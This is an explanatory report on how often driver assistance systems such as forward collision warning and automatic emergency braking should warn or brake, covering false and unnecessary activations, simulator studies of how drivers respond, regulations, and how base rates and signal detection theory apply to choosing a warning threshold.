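# How often driver assistance should warn or intervene, and what drivers accept

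## What warning and braking systems do, and how they can be wrong

A driver assistance system monitors the road with sensors and helps the driver. Some systems only give a warning, which is a sound, light or vibration that leaves the driver in full control. Others make an intervention, which means they briefly brake or steer on their own. Each warning or intervention is called an activation.

Four systems come up often in this report. Forward collision warning (FCW) warns of an impending crash with something ahead. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes by itself when a crash is imminent and the driver has not done enough. Lane departure warning alerts a driver whose car is drifting across the lane markings, and lane keeping assistance steers the car back.

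AEB is now required by law in much of the world. It has been mandatory for newly registered cars in the European Union since July 2024 (Betschinske and Peters, 2025, *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*). The US rule requires both AEB and FCW (*Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations). As of August 2026, it applied to most light vehicles built from September 1, 2029. The regulator, NHTSA, has moved to delay the deadline by two years, according to its press release *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*.

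### One drive, four systems

Lane departure warning alerts the driver but does not steer the car. Suppose a driver reaches for something on the passenger seat and her car drifts towards the edge of its lane. A camera tracks the lane markings, and the steering wheel vibrates as the car nears the line. She feels the vibration and steers back.

A few kilometres later she drifts again and this time ignores the vibration. Lane keeping assistance steers gently, or brakes one or more wheels, until the car is back in its lane.

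A driver in town is looking at a shop front when the car ahead slows for a queue. Her car's forward collision warning (FCW) beeps and lights a red symbol in front of her. She brakes too lightly, so the car adds the missing braking force. If she had not braked at all, the car would have braked on its own. *Driver Assistance Technologies*, a guide for car buyers from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), classes both responses as automatic emergency braking (AEB).

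The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020) sets the conditions for approving AEB in cars and vans. Once the system detects an imminent collision, it must command a deceleration of at least 5.0 m/s², roughly half the acceleration of gravity. If the car is closing too fast for AEB to avoid the crash, the system must warn the driver at least 0.8 seconds before braking, provided it can anticipate the collision that early. A proposed amendment, *UN R152* (2026) from UNECE, the UN commission that oversees these regulations, keeps the 0.8-second minimum. The driver can cancel the braking at any point by a deliberate act such as flooring the accelerator.

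Braking systems are also required to prevent a collision only up to a certain speed. On a dry road, a passenger car approaching a stationary car at 40 km/h must stop without touching it, but at 60 km/h it is allowed to hit the other car at 35 km/h.

The woman is responsible for the car throughout this drive, even during the second or two when the system intervenes. NHTSA lists warnings, emergency braking and lane keeping under the heading "You Drive, You Monitor".

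### From sensor to brake

Warning and braking systems use sensors to monitor the road and software to identify objects from the sensor signals. The software predicts where each object and the car will go, then estimates how dangerous the encounter will be. If the estimate exceeds a set threshold, the system warns the driver or brakes.

In *Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking*, Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan (2026) equipped a golf cart with a radar, a camera and an actuator that pulls the brake pedal. The software keeps radar reflections from up to 25 metres ahead, groups neighbouring ones that move at similar speeds, and tracks each group as one object. It then checks the small patch of the camera image where the object should appear. If at least 2.5% of the pixels in the patch lie on a visible edge, the software treats the object as real, without trying to identify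 it. The cart brakes if the object is between 3 and 25 metres away and less than 3.5 seconds from impact.

Errors can occur at each step, beginning with the sensor. Radar produces ghost returns, which are reflections that don't correspond to a real object. The cart's software therefore waits until an object has appeared in three consecutive radar updates. This removes most ghosts but delays the response. Betschinske and Peters built a similar delay into a simplified AEB system for simulation. A predicted collision must persist for more than 0.3 seconds before the system may respond to it. At a closing speed of 50 km/h, the gap shrinks by about four metres in that time.

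The camera was less reliable in the evening. By day, about 77% of the patches that the cart's check confirmed contained an obstacle. In the evening, street lamps and shiny surfaces added edges to the image, and the figure fell to 27%.

The system also has to predict where the car itself is heading. In *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026) describe two errors that can occur on a tight bend when the monitored zone does not follow the curve. The zone can be too wide beside the path, so that the system mistakes kerbs and parked cars for obstacles in the way, or too narrow along the outer edge, so that a real obstacle enters it only when there is no longer room to brake. Their system is a backup for automated vehicles, but the geometry is the same for a car with a human driver.

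The golf cart seems to have had a problem of this sort. It braked in each of three test runs without a threat, mostly with objects near the cart but outside its path. Akula and colleagues attribute this to their permissive camera threshold. But an object beside the path also has plenty of edges, and their stated braking rule doesn't test whether an object is in the cart's path.

A system can also be wrong because other road users don't do what it predicts. To isolate this error, Betschinske and Peters ran their simplified system on drone recordings of real traffic and gave it the recorded position, speed and acceleration of every road user in view, so sensor errors could not affect the results. The system predicted each path by continuing the present motion for up to five seconds. Whenever it would have braked, they used what the other road user actually did next to check whether the car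 would have hit them if it had not slowed down.

The predicted collision would have happened in 36 of the 204 usable cases, but not in the other 168. The rule for judging predictions tended to count doubtful ones as false, and the system was deliberately crude, so this result is not the error rate of a car on sale. Still, three engineers who reviewed the events mostly agreed with the verdicts. The setting mattered a great deal. Almost 36,000 km of motorway driving produced no braking, while 602 km at intersections, where people turn and cross, produced 169 of the 250 events with complete recordings.

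### Time to collision

The most common estimate of danger is time to collision (TTC), the number of seconds until impact if both parties keep their current speed and course. It equals the distance between them divided by the speed at which that distance is shrinking.

A car doing 80 km/h behind one doing 20 km/h closes the gap at 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second. The US standard's test for slower-moving traffic begins at a time to collision (TTC) of 5.0 seconds, which for these two cars is a gap of about 83 metres. The system simulated by Betschinske and Peters brakes partially once TTC falls below 1.6 seconds, here 27 metres, and fully below 0.6 seconds, here 10 metres. Those thresholds come from a commercial system of 2009.

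Time to collision (TTC) can be misleading because it assumes that both cars keep their present speed. Two cars travelling at 80 km/h, 12 metres apart, have no TTC because the gap isn't shrinking. If the front car brakes at half the acceleration of gravity, one of the cases the US standard covers, the TTC after one second is about 1.9 seconds. But if the front car keeps braking and the driver behind does nothing, they will crash 1.2 seconds from that point. Other measures, such as the time left until braking must begin, matter for the timing of an activation, but each also assumes something about what people will do next.

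### Four outcomes, and two ways to be wrong

Any situation the system assesses ends in one of four ways.

| | The system acts | The system does not act |
|---|---|---|
| **The danger is real** | Correct activation | Miss |
| **There is no danger** | Wrong activation | Correct silence |

An activation that comes too late to help also counts as a miss.

Using the table requires deciding whether a danger was real, and Betschinske and Peters found three ways of doing this in the literature. Some researchers ask whether the driver would have wanted the system to act. Others ask whether the risk exceeded some measured level, and a third group counts an intervention as required only if a collision would otherwise have been inevitable. These standards can give different results for the same event. If the car ahead brakes to turn right and will be out of the lane in two seconds, TTC may fall below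 the threshold, so a warning is correct by the measured-risk standard. It is wrong by the other two, since the driver behind can see what is happening and no crash follows. Even with the recordings to review, the three engineers all agreed on whether the braking was correct in only 73% of cases.

Wrong activations come in two kinds, which differ in how the driver can interpret them. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, made this distinction for warnings, and it also applies to braking.

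In a false activation, the system warns or brakes when there is no threat, and the driver cannot explain why. The usual example is the steel plate that road crews lay over a trench. A car can drive over it, but it is also a large piece of metal straight ahead. If the car brakes hard there, the driver sees an empty road. The US standard in the eCFR includes a test with a plate 25 millimetres thick, in which AEB may not add 0.25 g or more to any braking by the driver.

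An unnecessary activation occurs when the system rates a situation as dangerous but the driver does not. In one of the events Lees and Lee used, the car ahead slows at a moderate 0.2 g to turn right, and the driver behind expects it to clear the lane. The warning does not help the driver, but its cause is obvious.

Which kind an alarm belongs to can change as the driver learns what causes it. A driver who has worked out that steel plates set off her car's warnings will understand the next one. Lees and Lee list eight types of alarm, including one for warnings that the designer never intended but the driver can explain, such as those set off by roadside objects on a bend. Two kinds are enough for most purposes, and the distinction matters because drivers in their simulator responded quite differently to each.

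### Acceptance, trust and compliance

It is easy to say that wrong activations make drivers "lose confidence" in a system, but that runs together at least three things.

Acceptance is the driver's willingness to have the system and keep it on. Researchers measure it by ratings, intention to buy or actual use. Trust is an attitude, which Lees and Lee describe as the driver's view of whether the system will help identify hazards when the situation is uncertain and the driver is vulnerable. They distinguish compliance, the readiness to respond when the system warns, from reliance, the willingness to depend on the warnings to point out threats.

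Drivers' trust in FCW may not match how they respond to it or whether they leave it on. One driver may be convinced that FCW would catch a real emergency but switch it off because the beeping wakes the baby. Another may think little of it but brake at every beep because braking takes little effort, and never look for the off switch. A survey that asks only about trust would not show how either driver uses the system.

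Regulators worry mainly about acceptance, because a system can't prevent crashes if the driver has switched it off. The United Nations regulation states that false warnings and false braking should not be so common that they encourage drivers to do this. It also requires designs that avoid braking where the driver "would not recognise an impending collision", which comes close to making the driver's own view the standard. According to the minutes in UNECE's *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025), the French representative at a UN meeting in September 2025 raised media accounts of false activations and said that the French market surveillance authority had received hundreds of reports. The car makers' representative replied that pressing the accelerator suppresses unwanted braking. That is true, but a driver whose car has just braked for no visible reason would have to think quickly to do it.

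### Why fewer wrong activations mean more misses

With a given sensor and prediction method, a designer can reduce wrong activations only by accepting more misses or later activation. Jones (2007), in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, explains that earlier collision warnings give the driver more time to avoid a collision but more often turn out to be unneeded.

The golf cart puts numbers on it. Akula and colleagues tested their camera check on 317 image patches, about half of which held an obstacle. At the threshold they used, the check wrongly confirmed 80 empty patches and missed one obstacle. At a stricter threshold the wrong confirmations fell to 24 and the misses rose to 29. (Real roads do not offer one danger for every non-danger, and that changes the arithmetic considerably.)

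Better equipment or better prediction can reduce both false alarms and missed threats. Pan and colleagues cite work by Han and others in which the monitored zone changed shape with the steering angle and speed, which reduced false detections of guardrails and caught more of the real threats. But the improved system still needs a threshold, so designers still have to trade one kind of error against the other, although there are fewer errors overall.

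A system can also become more certain by waiting. In a second or so the turning car will either have left the lane or not, and the system could then act with far fewer mistakes, but it would have a second less to brake. Either way, it has to act before anyone knows whether the crash would have happened. The usual advice is that an unobtrusive system should act only when necessary, so its designers have to work out what "necessary" can mean here and how to find out whether drivers agree.

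## How drivers react to false and unnecessary warnings

People who receive false or unnecessary warnings tend to respond less to the next one. Psychologists call this the cry wolf effect, after Aesop's fable and a 1984 book by Shlomo Breznitz. It is the main reason to think that wrong activations make driving less safe as well as more annoying.

*Compliance with Monitoring Requests, Biomechanical Readiness, and Take-Over Performance* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes how Breznitz demonstrated the effect with electric shocks. He warned participants three minutes before a shock was due. While they waited, they could pay to weaken it by pressing a pedal. He then announced that the shock would not come. When he repeated the warning and cancellation, participants became less likely to press the pedal, pressed it fewer times and took longer to start.

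One explanation is that people learn how often a signal coincides with a need to act. Kaß's (2019) doctoral thesis, *Unnecessary Alarms in Driving*, describes a laboratory experiment by Kiesel and Miller in which participants had to respond on some trials and hold still on others. For one group, an extra tone sounded on 75% of the trials that needed a response and 25% of the trials that didn't. For another group, the proportions were reversed. The tone was not an instruction for either group, but the first group responded to it much faster.

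### Compliance and reliance

The cry wolf effect is a loss of compliance. Drivers also learn from the absence of a warning. Meyer (2004), whom Kaß follows, defines reliance as taking no action as long as the system gives no warning. For example, a driver relies on forward collision warning if she keeps reading a message because the system has not beeped.

Researchers including Dixon and Wickens link compliance and reliance to different errors. False activations, which studies of warnings call false alarms, mainly reduce compliance. Misses mainly reduce reliance. A driver whose system failed to warn her about a stopped car will watch the road more closely herself, which is not necessarily bad.

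Abe, Itoh and Tanaka (2002), in *Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems*, found that false alarms lowered drivers' trust and slowed their braking. When the system failed to give an alarm, the delay came earlier, as drivers were slower to recognise the danger while they waited for a warning. Excessive trust also led to long delays, so a designer who removes every wrong warning may push drivers towards trusting the system too much.

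### Two kinds of wrong warning at the same rate

The clearest evidence that false and unnecessary alarms have different effects comes from Lees and Lee. They had 64 drivers aged 20 to 35 drive for about 27 minutes on a simulated urban road with a 56 km/h limit. Every driver faced the same 17 events. Twelve looked risky but needed no response, such as a large vehicle that drifted into the driver's lane and moved back. Four were more severe versions of these that did need a response. In the last event, a parked car suddenly pulled out.

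Sixteen drivers had no warning system, and sixteen had one that warned only of the five real dangers. The other 32 received those five warnings and twelve wrong ones, so 29% of their warnings were correct. For half of these drivers, the wrong warnings were unnecessary alarms, which came at the twelve harmless events, where the cause was visible. For the other half, they came 100 metres before or after each event, with nothing to explain them. Half the drivers in every group also had to search through a list of phrases on a touch screen.

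Drivers braked for 82% of the unnecessary alarms and slowed by 12 km/h on average. They braked for 35% of the false alarms and slowed by less than 1 km/h. The kind of alarm explained about 70% of the variation in slowing that other factors did not (partial eta squared of 0.70). Drivers also braked for these events without a warning, though less often, so part of the difference came from the events themselves.

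Every system warned of the four real dangers at the same moment, so these are the better test. Drivers who had experienced unnecessary alarms braked more often than any other group, including drivers whose system had always been accurate. Drivers who had experienced false alarms slowed down less and swerved more often than either of those groups, much like drivers with no system. The type of system had a substantial effect on how much drivers slowed (partial eta squared 0.35). Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.8 with unnecessary alarms, 3.3 with the accurate system and 2.5 with false alarms.

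Lees and Lee's explanation is that drivers can learn what the system reacts to from an unnecessary alarm, but learn nothing from a false alarm because it seems random. Another possible explanation is that the unnecessary alarms reminded drivers twelve times to be careful around exactly these vehicles, since the harmless events were milder versions of the dangerous ones. Drivers in this group often reacted to the real dangers before the warning sounded, which suggests that they had become more watchful, regardless of what they thought of the system. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

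Among drivers without the touch-screen task, those whose system gave no wrong warnings took their foot off the accelerator later than those with no system. They may have been waiting for the warning. Among distracted drivers, those with the accurate system took their foot off sooner than those with no system, and every system helped, even the one with false alarms.

The results warrant caution because collisions were rare and spread fairly evenly across the groups, and the type of system made no measurable difference when the parked car pulled out. With sixteen drivers per group, the study could detect only large effects. Wrong warnings were also far more frequent than on real roads. Drivers in the two error-prone groups heard about one warning per mile, compared with one per 100 miles in a road trial that Lees and Lee cite.

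### Warnings about hazards the driver cannot see

A driver can usually check a collision warning by looking at the car ahead, but not if the warning concerns a cyclist hidden behind parked cars. Naujoks, Kiesel and Neukum (2016), in *Cooperative warning systems*, studied a system that would warn of such hidden hazards using information from other vehicles or from sensors at the junction.

Eighty drivers each spent about 45 minutes in a simulator and met twelve conflicts in which they would crash unless they slowed down. Twenty drivers had no warnings. The others had either a perfect system or one that added eight wrong warnings to the twelve correct ones, which made it 60% reliable. The wrong warnings were either false, meaning that no other road user was in sight, or unnecessary, for example when a cyclist was waiting at the junction. Half of the drivers with a system saw only a symbol projected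 in front of them, and the other half also heard a tone.

Naujoks and colleagues counted a near miss whenever the car came within one second of the other road user. Without warnings, this happened in 78% of the conflicts.

| Type of system | Symbol and tone | Symbol only |
|---|---|---|
| All warnings correct | 12% | 6% |
| 60% correct, the rest false | 19% | 9% |
| 60% correct, the rest unnecessary | 1% | 16% |

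When there was a tone, the results resembled those of Lees and Lee. Drivers who had received false alarms braked 0.13 seconds later than the average for the three systems, and those who had received unnecessary alarms braked 0.14 seconds earlier. When there was only a symbol, reliability had no significant effect on braking or near misses. Naujoks and colleagues suggest that drivers forgive a less urgent warning more easily. The projected symbol was also easy to check, because drivers didn't have to look away from the road.

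Each combination had only ten drivers, so small differences in the table don't mean much. Unnecessary alarms went with the fewest near misses when there was a tone and the most when there wasn't. The difference without a tone was not statistically significant, but it is a reason not to assume that unnecessary alarms generally improve driving.

The comparison with unassisted driving is much clearer. Even the worst system in the table cut near misses by about three quarters. Wickens and Dixon concluded in a 2007 review that warnings do not help people if they are less than about 70% reliable, give or take about 14 points. Here, warnings that were 60% reliable still helped, probably because drivers had no other way of knowing about the hidden road user.

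On a scale from 1 to 5, drivers rated the helpfulness of the warnings at 4.8 for the perfect system, 4.4 with unnecessary alarms and 3.8 with false alarms. They gave false alarms lower ratings whether or not they heard the tone, although only those who heard it braked later. Their willingness to use the system in everyday driving did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

### What happens when unnecessary alarms keep coming

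Most experiments last less than an hour, which is too short to show whether drivers get tired of warnings they understand but don't need. Kaß examined unnecessary alarms in four simulator studies. Drivers accepted an unnecessary alarm less than a useful one, but their acceptance of the system as a whole did not fall. They responded moderately at first and less strongly as the alarms repeated. She judges the overall effects to be "rather uncritical".

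Kaß also explains why drivers and systems assess danger differently. A system calculates time to collision (TTC) from physical measurements. A driver also knows what she is about to do and has an idea of what the other driver will do. If she closes in on a lorry because she is about to overtake it, TTC becomes short and the system warns her, even though she already knows that the conflict will disappear.

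This may explain why drivers braked for 82% of unnecessary alarms in Lees and Lee's simulator study and 66% in Zarife's, but for only 19% in a large trial on real roads. In the simulators, drivers could not tell how the situation would end. In Zarife's study, for instance, a cyclist rode towards the road and turned onto the pavement at the last moment. On real roads, drivers often can tell, and over months they also learn which situations set off the alarm. If Kaß is right, the extra caution that Lees and Lee observed may be typical of a driver's first half hour with a system and may not last.

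Cotté, Meyer and Coughlin (2001) gave some drivers alarms that roadside objects could have caused, and gave others alarms with no apparent cause. Frequent alarms of either kind made drivers less likely to comply. Sullivan and colleagues (2008) found that drivers responded more slowly to a lane departure warning when the previous warning had been unnecessary than when it had been correct.

The false alarms from roadside objects suggest that seeing the cause of a warning helps only up to a point. A driver who sees that a signpost set off the alarm understands what happened, but she also learns that the system can't distinguish a signpost from a car in her lane. A warning about a pedestrian who steps up to the kerb and stops is different, because a careful human passenger might have given the same warning.

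### Pedestrians who stop at the kerb

Large, Harvey and colleagues tested pedestrian warnings in *Exploring the Relationship between False Alarms and Driver Acceptance*. Twenty-four drivers each made twelve five-minute drives along a simulated high street. In every drive, five pedestrians walked up to the road, and some crossed. On the drives with warnings, the system warned of all five. The researchers call the warnings about pedestrians who stayed on the kerb false alarms, but "unnecessary alarms" fits better because the driver could see the pedestrian.

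Earlier warnings were more often wrong, meaning that the pedestrian stayed on the kerb. The share of wrong warnings was 20% when the system warned at a time to collision of 2 seconds, 40% at 3 seconds, 60% at 4 seconds and 80% at 5 seconds. Drivers trusted the system most when it warned at 3 or 4 seconds, and said they would be most likely to use the 4-second version. Their annoyance ratings did not differ significantly between the versions.

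The results show that drivers can trust a system that is often wrong, provided that its warnings come at a useful time and drivers can see the reason for them. They don't show that drivers prefer a system that is wrong about half the time, because every change in the error rate came with a change in timing, and the study can't separate the effects of the two. The 2-second warnings had the fewest errors and the lowest trust, and Large and colleagues think that drivers found them too late for comfort.

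Some drivers also responded to warnings only partially, especially the earliest ones. They slowed down but waited to see whether the pedestrian was going to cross before stopping. This is good driving, but a study that records only whether the driver braked would count it as compliance with a wrong alarm.

### When the first warning is wrong

Two Swedish simulator experiments tested alerts that prompt drivers to make way for an ambulance or police car approaching from behind. The alerts are based on the emergency vehicle's predicted route, so if it turns off, the driver gets an urgent request to move over but no vehicle arrives. The driver may guess that it turned off, but can't see that it did.

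In the earlier experiment, reported in *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles* (Weibull, Lidestam and Prytz, 2023), 110 drivers travelled at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway for half an hour. An emergency vehicle could appear on three occasions. A control group got no alerts, and the rest got a true or false alert each time. Drivers with true alerts moved over an average of 17.5 seconds after the vehicle became visible, compared with 21.1 seconds in the control group.

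On the third occasion, drivers who had received only true alerts moved over after 14.2 seconds. Those who had received at least one false alert took 18.3 seconds, about as long as if they had learnt nothing since the second occasion. The paper reports an effect of 2.68 standard deviations, but its means and spreads imply one between 0.8 and 1, which is still large. Two false alerts seemed to slow drivers more than one, but the difference was not significant.

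In the later experiment, reported in *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026) varied the order of the alerts. All 80 drivers received two true alerts and one false alert, which came first for half of them and second for the rest. The researchers measured how many seconds each driver held up the emergency vehicle.

One false alert was enough to make drivers delay the vehicle longer at their first true alert. The delay was 1.6 seconds for drivers whose first alert was true and 8.5 seconds for those who had already received a false one. One true alert was enough to remove most of this difference, and at the next true alert the delays were 3.6 and 4.0 seconds.

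The two experiments do not fully agree. In the 2023 experiment, drivers took 17.9 seconds to respond to the next alert if the first had been false and 17.1 seconds if it had been true, a difference that was not significant. The later study found that a false first alert had a large effect. It measured delay instead of the time taken to move over, and its drivers were older on average, but neither fact obviously explains the disagreement. The large effect needs to be replicated before anyone designs around it.

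*Towards a Predictive Model of Driver Acceptance of Active Collision Avoidance Systems* (Large, Banks and colleagues, 2018) reviewed work on other kinds of automation in which early errors damaged trust more than later ones. Naujoks and colleagues gave every driver with a system a training drive in which all the warnings were correct. If first impressions matter, this may have protected those drivers from the worst effects of the false alarms that followed.

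Zhang and colleagues observed a similar recovery in a self-driving car. The car asked its occupant to watch the road as it approached certain zebra crossings, and at some of these the driver then had to brake for pedestrians. All 37 participants with usable data looked up every time, but they tended to prepare their hands and feet less after a request that led to nothing and more after a real emergency. Among drivers with usable foot recordings, none of the four who had met no emergency had moved a foot towards the pedals by the third request, while all four who had met two emergencies had done so.

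These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that compliance does not disappear all at once. The drivers kept looking up, which takes almost no effort, but stopped doing the parts of the response that took more.

### Experiments in which the warnings made no difference

The studies so far suggest that imperfect warnings still help, but Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, found conditions in which they did not help. Participants watched one- to five-second clips of real dashcam footage and pressed a key when they noticed a hazard.

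In the first experiment, every clip contained a hazard, and 46 drivers had to say whether it was on the left or right. In one block of trials, three short beeps accompanied 80% of the clips, at times ranging from half a second before the hazard began to a tenth of a second after. The beeps made responses faster at every timing. The earliest beeps cut response times by about 0.4 seconds compared with no beeps and lowered accuracy by about three percentage points. Drivers coped well when warnings were imprecisely timed or occasionally absent.

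The second experiment added false alarms. Only half of the clips contained a hazard, and 48 new drivers had to decide whether each clip did. The presence or absence of a beep was correct 80% of the time for one group and 50% of the time for the other, so the second group's beeps carried no information. Beeps did not help either group detect hazards faster or more accurately. A further statistical test suggested that the beeps had no effect, rather than that the study had missed one.

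It makes sense to ignore a beep that is right half the time. It is more surprising that drivers in the other group gained nothing from their beep, even though it meant the chance of a hazard was 80% rather than 50%.

Other studies found that the rate of false alarms mattered little, or that a high rate even helped in one respect. Song and Wolfe cite simulator experiments by Maltz and Shinar and by Schwarz and Fastenmeier in which compliance was similar at different false-alarm rates. They also cite Fu and colleagues (2019), whose drivers learnt to ignore an oversensitive system and so suffered less when it missed a real danger. In a study that Weibull and colleagues reviewed in 2023, drivers aged 18 to 24 changed their behaviour only when more than 60% of the warnings were false, and drivers over 60 did not change theirs at all.

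Kaß reports that Cummings and colleagues (2007) found that more false alarms made drivers more likely to react to any given one, which is nearly the opposite of the cry wolf effect. Drivers correctly ignored 98% of the false alarms when 25% of all alarms were false, but only 61% when 75% were false.

### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement makes sense given how well drivers could have managed without the warning. In the study by Naujoks and colleagues, parked cars or oncoming traffic hid the other road user, so a warning that was right 60% of the time was far better than none. The distracted drivers in Lees and Lee's study were in a similar position because they were looking at a touch screen. Song and Wolfe's participants were watching a large television with nothing else to do, and they located about 93% of the hazards correctly, so a beep could help them very little.

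The number of false alarms drivers hear also matters. Song and Wolfe point out that their participants heard at least 20 in a session, whereas the simulator studies with milder results used eight or fewer. They suggest that drivers may tolerate a certain number and then start ignoring them. But a fixed number can't explain the other findings. Twelve false alarms lowered compliance in Lees and Lee's study, eight had an effect in Naujoks and colleagues' study only when there was a tone, and a single one delayed the Swedish drivers in 2026. The order of the alarms, their urgency and the number of correct ones in between probably matter as much as the count.

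The base rate, which is how often real dangers occur among the situations the system judges, also differed between experiments. When every clip contained a hazard, participants could take a beep only as a signal to respond. When half the clips did, participants first had to decide whether there was a hazard, and they took about 1.7 seconds to respond, up from 0.3. In the extra time, they may have found what they needed in the clip itself. All of these experiments contain far more danger than ordinary driving. Drivers in the Naujoks study met a potential crash about every four minutes, which must have kept them readier to brake than drivers normally are. Song and Wolfe consider their own response times optimistic because danger was so frequent.

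Finally, drivers cannot always find a reason for a wrong warning. A beep at a random moment in a clip of a few seconds has no apparent cause, but in a continuous simulated drive, the driver can usually find a car or pedestrian that might have set it off. Song and Wolfe think this may have led participants in simulators to treat some false alarms as unnecessary ones. If so, researchers' labels do not always match what drivers experienced, and studies of "false alarms" with opposite results may have tested different things.

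### When the car brakes or steers for no reason

None of these experiments tested a car braking for an obstacle that wasn't there. Drivers can ignore a false beep but not hard braking, which slows the car while they are still working out what has happened and forces the driver behind to react as well.

During an unwanted activation, a driver might brake harder, press the accelerator, or do nothing until it ends. If the system steers, she may steer against it, and the car could swing the other way when the system stops steering. These reactions are all plausible, but the warning experiments can't show how common they are. Neither can the hundreds of reports of unwanted activations that reached the French authorities, because complaints include little about what the driver did in the first second.

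Some indirect evidence suggests that warnings can make drivers react more strongly. Kaß cites laboratory work in which a sudden sound made people respond more forcefully and apparently before they had taken in all the available information. In the simulator of Lees and Lee, drivers who received unnecessary alarms also slowed more for harmless vehicles than drivers with no warning system. Drivers may not react any more calmly when the car itself has started to brake. They may also find unneeded braking less acceptable than an unneeded beep, even when they can see why the car braked, because they have still lost speed.

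### What a designer may assume

Lees and Lee advise designers to put more effort into removing false alarms than unnecessary ones. This is a reasonable default for warnings, because false alarms lowered trust or compliance in most of the experiments that tested them directly, and drivers rated them worse even when their braking did not change. Cotté and colleagues' results suggest that the cause of an alarm needs to be sensible as well as visible.

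Unnecessary alarms seem to do little harm in the short term, but designers shouldn't count on them to make drivers safer. The improvement in compliance was observed in sessions of less than an hour, and Kaß found that responses weaken with repetition. Needless braking is also a drawback in dense traffic. Some researchers argue that a few unnecessary alarms are useful because a driver who has never heard the warning may not know how to respond to a real one. Kaß replies that no system is likely to be reliable enough for this problem to arise.

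A miss allows whatever harm the system could have prevented, and its effect on the driver depends on how obvious the danger was. Lees and Lee cite research in which people lost trust in an aid that missed something they had easily seen themselves, even if it did better than they could on difficult cases. A miss is more serious if the driver had not seen the danger, especially if she has learned to wait for the warning after long use of a good system.

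The experiments therefore support a rough ranking of wrong warnings, but none measured how many false alarms a driver would tolerate in return for one prevented crash. That number would probably depend on whether the warning is a quiet symbol or a loud tone, and whether the driver is watching the road or looking at a phone.

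## Setting the threshold when real dangers are rare

Designers have to set a threshold even if they don't know how many false alarms drivers would accept for each prevented crash, and any threshold implies some acceptable number. Signal detection theory is the standard way to work out the effects of a given threshold. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory*, trace it to 1950s work on electronic receivers picking out radio signals from noise.

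### Two overlapping distributions

Suppose a forward collision warning system gives every situation a danger score. A designer can set its threshold in four steps.

1. Record a large number of situations and establish afterwards which of them were real dangers.
2. Plot the scores of the harmless situations. Most are low, but a few are high, such as when the car ahead brakes sharply and then turns off.
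3. Plot the scores of the real dangers on the same axis. Most are high, but a few are low, such as when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. The two curves overlap.
4. Choose a score as the threshold and read off two numbers. The hit rate is the share of real dangers that score above it. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless situations that score above it, and it includes both false and unnecessary activations.

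A stricter threshold lowers both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. For the camera check on Akula and colleagues' golf cart, a stricter threshold lowered the hit rate from 99% to 82% and the false-alarm rate from 51% to 15%.

To catch more dangers without more false alarms, the designer has to move the two curves apart, which takes better sensors or better prediction. The usual measure of the distance between them is d′ ("d-prime"), which Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, calculate as

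d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Wiczorek and Meyer gave people one of two aids for spotting faulty products. Half of the products were faulty. The better aid had a d′ of 2.6 and its alarms were right 90% of the time, compared with 1.05 and 70% for the other.

In *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) show the difference between moving the threshold and moving the curves. The team, from the car maker Li Auto, trained a model to decide when to brake and tested it in simulation on 2,000 accidents and 6,000 harmless but misleading scenes. One score out of 100 measured how well the model prevented or softened collisions, and another measured how little it braked in the harmless scenes.

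Li Auto's existing hand-written rules scored 47.5 and 96.2. Two established training methods raised the first score to about 62 but lowered the second to 82–86, much as a more lenient threshold would. The team's method scored 67.8 and 97.7, better than the rules on both. Part of the improvement came from rejecting training labels that marked a scene as dangerous when the time to collision was over ten seconds.

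### Why most warnings can be wrong even if the system is good

The chance that a warning is right depends on how often real dangers occur (the base rate), as well as on the system's hit rate and false-alarm rate. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argued in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that collisions are so rare that even a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate would mostly warn of collisions that were not going to happen.

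Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car meets one real danger and 10,000 harmless situations that look similar in 100,000 km, about four years of driving for an average American. The system responds to 95% of the real dangers and 0.1% of the look-alikes.

- Right activations: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95
- Wrong activations: 10,000 × 0.001 = 10
- Share of activations that are right: 0.95 / (0.95 + 10) = about 9%

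This detector is excellent, with a d′ of about 4.7, but ten of its eleven activations are wrong. If only 0.01% of the look-alikes triggered it and it still caught as many dangers, there would be one wrong activation, and about 49% of activations would be right. A stricter threshold alone would not achieve this. If both curves are normal, a threshold strict enough to lower the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would catch only about 85% of the dangers.

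Early systems did far worse than this. The road trial that Lees and Lee cite, reported in 2005, produced 0.45 false alarms per 100 miles, equivalent to about 280 per 100,000 km.

The base rate also explains why results from a test set can look much better than results on the road. Pan and colleagues simulated crossing traffic, and their system braked in 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable collisions and in 799 of 71,497 harmless trials. About 97% of these activations were correct, but the test contained one avoidable collision for every two harmless trials. If the system braked at the same rates with 10,000 harmless trials for each avoidable collision, fewer than 1% of its activations would be correct.

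Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested a monitor that predicts whether a self-driving car's planned path will cause a collision. They set the threshold so that the monitor caught half of the collisions. In simulated scenes, where about half of the cases were collisions, 95% of its alarms were correct. On recordings of real traffic, where collisions were a small minority, 47% to 63% were correct, depending on the planning software. The scenes also differed in other ways, so the difference in collision rates may not explain the whole gap.

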